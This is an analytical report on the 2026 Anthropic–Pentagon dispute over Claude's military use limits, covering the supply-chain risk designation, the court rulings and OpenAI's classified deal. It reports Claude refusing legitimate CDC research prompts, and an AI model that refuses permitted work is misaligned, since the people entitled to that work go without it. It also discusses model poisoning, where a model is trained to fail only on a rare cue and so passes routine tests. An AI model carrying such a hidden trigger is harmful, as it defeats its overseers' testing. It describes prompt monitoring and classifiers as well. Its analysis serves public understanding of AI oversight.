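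Anthropic stated that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". The announcement includes no scores or comparison with the public models, and it doesn't mention an outside tester. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Safety Institute access to the public Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

The same tests may produce different results after a developer alters a model. Training a model to refuse less in one area might also make it more compliant in others, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic may have checked for this, but outsiders have only its assurance. This lack of outside evidence is a serious problem in a classified region, where the model's trained refusals may be the only one of Anthropic's own controls that still works.

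### The Maduro raid

In early January 2026, US special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and brought him to the United States, where he faced drug charges. The following month the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*. Two people told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid as well as to prepare for it. Neither the Journal nor Axios could establish exactly what Claude did.

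Without that detail, outsiders cannot judge whether the use broke Anthropic's rules. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, which could fall under the exception for foreign intelligence. Using Claude to help aim weapons would be much harder to defend under the published terms. Anthropic declined to confirm that the military had used Claude at all.

Press accounts agree that someone from Anthropic raised the raid with someone at Palantir, but they differ on what was said. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that an Anthropic official discussed the operation at a regular check-in between the two companies soon after the raid, and that a senior Palantir executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays the Journal's account,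 in which an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had deployed the model. A senior administration official told Axios that one executive had asked another whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot".

An official told Fox News that the Palantir executive then informed the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael described his alarm on a podcast in March. He said the incident had made him realise how heavily the department relied on Anthropic. Both the Pentagon and Palantir took the question as a possible threat to their access. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the matter with Amodei in person on 24 February.

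Amodei denied that Anthropic had expressed any concern to Palantir or discussed the raid with it beyond normal operating conversations. The company's spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

That qualification allows for a conversation at a regular meeting, so the accounts disagree more about what the conversation meant than about whether it happened. The Pentagon bases its interpretation on one Palantir executive's impression of a colleague's tone. Michael later described the incident in court as a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and he identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Several outlets reported that Anthropic asked something, which is fairly good evidence that it did, though they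 may have relied on some of the same people. There is only weak evidence that Anthropic threatened to withdraw Claude.

No public account suggests that Anthropic learned of the raid through its own monitoring. A source told Fox News that the company had visibility into classified and unclassified use, and Axios's source said Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy. Neither explained how Anthropic could know. If it could read the records on Palantir's platform, it would hardly have needed to ask whether Claude had been used. Anthropic later said in sworn evidence that it cannot access a model running on these networks.

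"Visibility" may instead have meant what Palantir and government users told Anthropic. Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance, so its cleared employees could receive some of that information. But Anthropic would then depend on Palantir to be candid about a customer it wanted to keep, and Palantir's executive had responded to a question about the raid by reporting the question to that customer.

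## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful purposes and the removal of Claude

The Pentagon was already changing its terms for buying AI when the Maduro raid became a grievance. In the AI strategy issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary in charge of procurement 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language overrides any narrower limits in the supplier's own policy.

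The order applies to any contract through which the Pentagon obtains AI services, so it covers integrators and cloud operators as well as developers. If Palantir promised the Pentagon any lawful use while its agreement with Anthropic still prohibited some lawful uses, it couldn't honor both agreements. Either Anthropic would have to drop those restrictions, or Palantir would have to use another model.

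Hegseth gave two more orders in the same memorandum that affect how easily the Pentagon can change supplier. He wanted new models in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also told programme managers to build AI systems from replaceable parts, documented well enough that another company could connect to them without the main contractor's help. He accepted that moving quickly carries risks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

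### From the first demand to the removal order

The Pentagon made its demand of Anthropic before the memorandum. Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the suppliers' contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Biden administration officials were to blame for their terms. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a court filing by Anthropic. Anthropic says in the filing that it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

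Michael's explanation is incomplete. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) points out that the Pentagon accepted the same two limits in July 2025, when President Trump was already in office.

Relations worsened in early December. According to Semafor, Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them, and Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

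On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept a lawful-use term by Friday 27 February. *Anthropic and the DoW*, a blog post from that week, gives the deadline as 5:01 p.m. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. He would use the Act, a law for mobilising industry in national emergencies, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms.

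Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that rule would have covered Amazon and Google, which are Pentagon contractors and two of Anthropic's biggest investors. The law professor Rozenshtein called that part of the announcement "flatly illegal" in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

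Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it by email on 4 March. The text was narrower than his post and, in Anthropic's reading, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The final deadline was therefore 2 September, which also applied to contractors for their Pentagon work.

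Anthropic sued over Hegseth's use of both laws. A district court struck down one designation in August, an appeals court upheld the other in September, and in November the government was opposing a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gives the two exceptions as "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons". The contract worded them slightly differently, prohibiting "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion.

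Both limits still allowed a great deal of military work. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop and automate both the selection of targets and the attack. Under that definition, Claude could propose targets as long as a person decided to strike. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He also supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so the surveillance limit applied to Americans at home.

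The wording leaves borderline cases unresolved. It is unclear whether monitoring five hundred Americans, or five thousand, would count as "mass" surveillance. An officer who approves a target every ten seconds may be in the loop only nominally. Neither side has published contract language that settles such cases.

### A supplier in the chain of command

The Pentagon didn't want Anthropic to interpret the limits on Claude's use. It said publicly that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Unlike Anthropic's managers, commanders answer to elected leaders and courts for what they do with a weapon or an intelligence system. If Anthropic both set and interpreted the limits, officers might plan an operation around Claude and then learn that the company considered it a breach.

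This objection applies equally to good and bad limits. Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary at the State Department, said the dispute was about a broader premise rather than Anthropic or its specific conditions. Once the Pentagon accepts two limits from one supplier, it has less reason to refuse ten from the next, and a system built from several companies' models would be subject to all their rules.

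Amodei replied that the limits covered "high-level usage areas" and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. That fairly describes a ban written into a contract in advance. It is less convincing in hard cases, where applying the ban to a particular operation is itself an operational decision.

The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse a request during an operation and that people would die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, lists two pieces of evidence behind this fear: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Another law firm's note, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

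A lawful-use term in a contract wouldn't prevent refusals that come from the model's training. Hegseth's memorandum calls for models free of constraints, and a developer would have to change the training as well as the contract to deliver one.

Michael also raised the possibility of sabotage, telling a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, as Fortune reported. On CNBC he argued that the policy preferences in Claude would "pollute" the supply chain and leave troops with ineffective equipment, according to Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon's supply chain, a top official says*. The worry about sabotage is reasonable, but it applies to every outside developer, including those that replaced Anthropic, because a company that accepts a lawful-use term is no less able to tamper with a model before delivery.

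Michael had changed his description of the dispute by 20 November. In a CNBC interview that day, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Those bans are in Anthropic's general usage policy. If Anthropic's court filing is right, the company had already offered to drop them for the Pentagon, so they can't explain why the talks failed. His point is stronger for contractors, because an arms manufacturer that buys Claude on ordinary commercial terms can't use it to design a missile. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's offer would have changed that.

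### Unreliable weapons and lawful surveillance

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei granted that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He argued that today's frontier models make too many mistakes to select and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

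A developer can make this argument credibly because it knows better than most customers how its model fails. The Pentagon could still reply that it tests weapons before fielding them and can judge reliability itself. Under Anthropic's terms, even a system that passed every military test would need the company's agreement.

Anthropic held that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights, and Amodei added that some of it is currently legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and do it for millions of people. A contract that permits any lawful use would permit this, so the Pentagon's assurance that it would obey the law didn't address Anthropic's concern.

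A reasonable objection is that Congress should close the gap in the law, rather than a company doing so by contract. Anthropic's position is easier to defend as a temporary measure. Amodei wrote that the law "has not yet caught up" with AI, and if a company waits for Congress, its model may be used for the purpose before Congress acts.

Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, the two limits had "not affected a single government mission to date", but it couldn't read the records of classified use. The potential operation in the Pentagon's evidence is the closest to a counterexample, though Steptoe doesn't identify it or suggest that Anthropic's terms stopped it. It also seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. If the limits had stopped nothing, the Pentagon gave up a working system and Anthropic lost a customer over uses the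 Pentagon hadn't needed.

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security. Warren made the same criticism in her letter. The threats are less contradictory than they look, because a customer that can't do without a product has more reason to worry about who controls it. That is a reason to find a second supplier, which the Pentagon could have done without a security designation. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon should "just cancel the contract and walk away", and Amodei had already accepted that it could choose other contractors. A group of former officials, including ex-CIA director Michael Hayden, told lawmakers that applying the designation to an American company for keeping such safeguards was a "category error".

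### Replacing Claude during a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, one day after Hegseth announced the designation. Claude was then part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence and targeting, which Palantir operates. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to organise material such as satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets. Officials also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

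The military therefore kept using Claude in a war after declaring it a security risk. Anthropic didn't try to stop this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to supply the company's models at nominal cost, with continuing support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. He said he didn't want troops to lose important tools during major combat operations.

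The move away from Claude began slowly. The White House reopened contact with Anthropic, and Trump called a deal "possible" after officials met Amodei on 17 April, Noury reported in Military Times. Two weeks later the Pentagon announced its May agreements for classified networks, which included SpaceX (the owner of xAI) but not Anthropic. In early June, three months after the removal order, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems.

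On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the move off Claude was "about 90%" complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven and Palantir's systems had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't explain whether the figure referred to systems, users or workload. By then the Pentagon had missed both Trump's six-month limit, which expired in late August, and the 2 September deadline in its own order.

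The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked because several people had told it that Claude was still in wide use. They said the military had used it as recently as the week before, including for operations against Iran, and multiple sources said it was embedded in Maven.

That conflicts with Michael's account. He was responsible for the move and had reason to present it as nearly finished. The BBC's sources were former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous, who may not have known the latest arrangements. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had connected other models to Maven months earlier and some units kept choosing Claude, but nobody has confirmed this. The late statement and the missed deadlines make it hard to believe the replacement was as quick as Michael suggested.

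Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play". An integrator must connect the replacement model and check that it reads the same data, follows the same instructions and makes no new mistakes that would mislead an analyst.

The new models' performance is hard to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Both men have an interest in the change looking like a success. A former senior defence official, however, told the BBC that there had been "concern with moving beyond Anthropic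 to OpenAI" and other tools.

The Pentagon may not have given up Claude entirely. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He also excluded the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer was narrower than the October statement and does not rule out other uses. The Pentagon could, for example, be using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. In May, Michael had described Mythos as a separate national security matter for the whole government.

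### The cost of leaving and of replacing

Anthropic could afford to lose its direct agreement with the Pentagon, worth at most $200 million. Growth rates in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* imply that the company's revenue was roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it refused Hegseth's terms. By the third quarter, revenue was $16.8 billion, and no customer accounted for more than a tenth of it.

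The designation threatened more than that one contract. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in November that contractors relying on Claude for federal work still faced legal risk. If Hegseth had been able to enforce his original ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, it might have lost the cloud companies that serve its models. A smaller developer, or one that sold mostly to governments, would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's demand.

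Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies of Claude on classified networks by itself, so refusing new terms didn't end the Pentagon's access. The military kept using Claude for about seven months after Amodei's refusal, and Anthropic couldn't check whether the military respected the two limits during that time.

Anthropic did control the supply of new models. That gives a developer some leverage over an agency that follows Hegseth's 30-day rule, because the agency would fall further behind with every release if it were cut off.

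The Pentagon plans to reduce its dependence on any one developer by using several. Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and that getting multiple models was his "number one idea". The replaceable parts described in Hegseth's memorandum would also make it easier to switch. If both plans work, the Pentagon should be able to remove the next model in much less than seven months, and a developer that threatens to leave will have less bargaining power.

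Developers could recover some of that bargaining power if they all insisted on the same limits. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, but it announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic.

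## What two courts found about a developer's power over a deployed model

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026. It challenged the Section 3252 designation in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, and the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Section 3252 covers buying technology for sensitive military systems, and Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

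Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. To argue this point, both sides had to explain, partly under oath, what a developer can do to a model already running on the Pentagon's network.

### The government's retreat on remote access

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon relied on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Pentagon had crossed Anthropic's limits. He called Claude a black box that might contain backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system.

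In a sworn declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he wrote only about the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

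Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case on 27 August, concluded that the government had effectively admitted its fear of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded".

### The sworn evidence

Anthropic's evidence came from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. For the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic only supplies the model, to either the Pentagon or its main contractor, and cannot access, alter or shut it down afterward. The model doesn't change by itself, although Michael's memorandum had warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

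Anthropic also can't patch a deployed model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it. Before each installation, the Pentagon and the cloud operators test the model's security and run their own evaluations. They give it prompts that resemble the real work and compare its answers with set baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

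Claude Gov has a monitoring program that logs a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The program can't block a request or affect the model's answer, whereas the safeguards on the commercial version can sometimes intervene. Judge Lin didn't say who, if anyone, reads the scores. Her finding that Anthropic has no direct view of the Pentagon's use contradicts the anonymous claim, made after the Maduro raid, that the company could see classified work.

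Judge Lin described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. By January 2026 that policy permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's published exceptions for governments are stricter and still ban malicious hacking.

The witnesses all worked for Anthropic, and their evidence wasn't tested at trial because Judge Lin ruled without one. But the government, which knew the networks and had a strong motive to contradict the witnesses, offered nothing in reply. It didn't claim that an audit of its existing Anthropic software had found any malicious or unintended intrusion. The evidence on remote access and shut-off is about as good as outsiders are likely to get.

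It is less clear what Anthropic could do before delivery. The government's remaining technical argument was "model poisoning", the possibility that Anthropic might secretly train a new version to misbehave. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every model and controls when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The government therefore failed to prove its argument in her court, but that doesn't show that the tests would catch a skilled saboteur. Any developer could train a model to fail only in response to a rare cue, and such a model could pass a test made up of ordinary prompts.

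### Judge Lin on sabotage and speech

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" could sabotage a national security system, add unwanted functions to it out of malice, or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed the law in 2010, when it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Judge Lin read the definition as covering covert acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she found no articulable reason to suspect that the Pentagon's rejection of those limits would lead the company to commit sabotage.

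Michael had argued in his memorandum that restrictive contract terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and that this was enough to meet the definition. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy.

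The call would have given Anthropic no technical power, since an officer could have used Claude without making it. But if Michael's account is accurate, it supports the Pentagon's complaint about the chain of command. An officer who meant to honour the contract might have had to wait for a company's permission in an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would have no part in operational decisions.

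The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated that none was available, but Judge Lin found no sign that anyone had examined the alternatives. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

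Judge Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. One reason Michael gave for the increased risk was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology when they announced the measures, one day after Amodei published his refusal. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe he thought he was dealing with a saboteur.

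The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Judge Lin rejected this, partly because the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, in which case signing would not have removed the risk.

She struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in the statute. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

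Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control" over lawful military uses. "Control" overstates a contract term that Anthropic couldn't enforce, but an officer may still not know which requests the model will refuse. The D.C. Circuit gave that uncertainty much more weight.

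### The D.C. Circuit's broader definition

In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation stayed in force, although Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the other one on 26 March.

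Katsas and Rao asked at the 19 May hearing whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

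The evidence on remote access did little to help Anthropic here. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the majority saw the risk in how Anthropic trains Claude, which could constrain military operations even if Anthropic can't access the model after deployment. Steptoe adds that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Neither firm lists future updates among the majority's reasons, although the government had made them its main technical argument in California.

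The majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. The agency was almost certainly the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose experience the government raised repeatedly in California. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

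This is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which is a different model, but it shows that a developer can fail to foresee a legitimate request. At a civilian agency, the company can hear about the mistake and help correct it. On a classified network, the company may not hear about it for some time. If the refusal comes from the model's training, the user there must wait for another model or find a different way to ask.

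The potential operation is harder to identify. It may be the one discussed at the December meeting, where, according to Michael, Anthropic asked for a call before any exception. It could also be the one an Anthropic executive questioned when talking to a software supplier, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Either way, the evidence is about what people at Anthropic thought, and they could not make a deployed Claude act on their opinion. The majority's argument from training is therefore stronger than its argument from Anthropic's terms.

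Henderson thought Section 4713 requires the same kind of malicious intent as Section 3252. Since nobody had shown any, she would have held that Hegseth used Section 4713 unlawfully. The majority didn't dispute that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, according to Steptoe, and disagreed with her only about whether the law required one.

### How the same facts led to opposite results

Both courts could accept that Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests and loses all access to it after delivery. Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" the system. Judge Lin took both terms to imply hostility and concealment, and the designation failed because Anthropic had shown neither.

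Section 4713 covers the risk from "any person", so the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. Its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". According to The Vanguard USA, which quotes Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". A developer arranges a model's behaviour by training it, and this meets the majority's definition if the result might stop a military system from working when an officer needs it. The definition can apply even if Anthropic has no access to the deployed model, because the manipulation took place before delivery. In the majority's view, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so it doesn't require a bad motive either.

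Both readings are defensible. The majority's reading gives more effect to "any person". Congress used that phrase in the newer law and "adversary" in the older one, and judges usually assume that a change of wording is deliberate. But judges also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and Henderson's reading fits the list better. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and data extraction, and training a model to decline dangerous requests seems out of place beside them.

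The courts disagreed about free speech, and the definitions don't explain why. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The majority found no connection between the two and treated the matter as a contract dispute. The majority could reasonably think that a company that refuses to permit a use is more likely to train its model against that use, which would make the refusal relevant to security. But Michael expressly listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons, so the finding of no connection at all is hard to accept.

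The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. Judge Lin thought a chance to respond would have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access. The majority held that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice afterwards and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. It also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedures the statute requires before a designation was harmless.

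Judge Lin had relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August in favour of Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". In that case, the court declined to presume that an earlier opportunity to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case decided that such an opportunity "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The majority's view has some support, because the Pentagon had reconsidered the designation by early June, after months of hearing Anthropic's side, and evidently kept it. But officials who have publicly called a decision final may be less open to persuasion than officials who haven't yet decided.

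### Which other suppliers the ruling could reach

Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, which counts as manipulation under the majority's definition. The only remaining question is whether a refusal might disrupt the Pentagon's work. The analysis on Mondaq similarly concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can all count as manipulation if they create that risk.

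Signing a lawful-use term wouldn't take a developer outside the definition. Suppose a company has accepted every term the Pentagon wants, but its model refuses to tell an officer planning an evacuation how a nerve agent spreads. The officer is no better off than if the company had refused the terms. Hegseth could cite that incident just as he cited the CDC's refusals.

The ruling may be narrower than that. According to Steptoe, the majority stressed that the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that rejects a contract term the Pentagon considers essential, so trained refusals may justify a designation only when the developer has also rejected such a term. That reading would protect the companies that signed, but it would treat two equally unreliable models differently because one developer accepted the term and the other did not. The designation would then serve mainly to win contract disputes,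 which the Pentagon can already do by buying from another supplier.

Some limits remain on either reading. Hegseth must still have reasonable grounds for his fear, though the majority accepted thin evidence of them, and he must consider less intrusive measures. Anthropic's argument that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" goes too far. The definition concerns certain products and the information they hold, so a company that sells boots to the army is at little risk, while one that sells mapping software designed not to display certain sites might be at more.

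This ruling could affect developers considerably even if the Pentagon never designates another one. Trained refusal is a developer's most durable control, but the ruling gives developers that want to keep their military customers a reason to remove refusals, including some that prevent serious accidents or misuse, from their government models.

The ruling may also discourage developers from telling the Pentagon what their models refuse to do, because the Pentagon could use that information as evidence for excluding them. According to Lawfare, the government was concerned about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. Disclosure would address that concern and let officers plan around the refusals. The Pentagon could remove this deterrent by agreeing that disclosed refusals, once tested and accepted, don't count as a supply-chain risk.

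The designation has limited practical reach for now. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. According to the analysis on Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Within a Pentagon contract, the surviving designation, under Section 4713, may be stricter than the Section 3252 designation that Judge Lin struck down. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department conceded that a contractor under the Section 3252 designation could still have used Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The contract clause for Section 4713 orders bars using an excluded product in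 performing the contract, and that ban would probably cover the same work.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicted with earlier due process decisions and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

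In its opposition, filed on 18 November, the government contended that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek reported. That is hard to accept because the majority went beyond Anthropic's refusal to sign a contract, and its definition may cover the ordinary training of every AI model the government buys.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the apparent conflict with the Hesai decision gives the judges another reason to rehear this one. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

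A second appeals court may have to consider the evidence. The government appealed Judge Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, paused that case at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

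## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On 27 February 2026, within hours of Hegseth's action against Anthropic, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, negotiations had begun only two days earlier. The agreement expanded a prototype contract worth up to $200 million that OpenAI had held since 2025.

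OpenAI published its account the next day. It named three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to the limits that Anthropic had refused to give up. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company protects them in four ways:

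- The models run only in a cloud. OpenAI doesn't put them on "edge" devices, which are hardware in the field such as drones.
- OpenAI runs the safety stack and has full discretion over it. It doesn't supply models without safety training.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
- The contract limits what the Pentagon may do.

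OpenAI said this set-up would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. The clauses it published give it no right to inspect records or audit the Pentagon's use, so its verification depends on what its software detects and its staff see.

### Red lines and contract terms

The published clauses first allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". A State Department official also wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026). The clauses then set limits, each narrower than the red line it is supposed to enforce.

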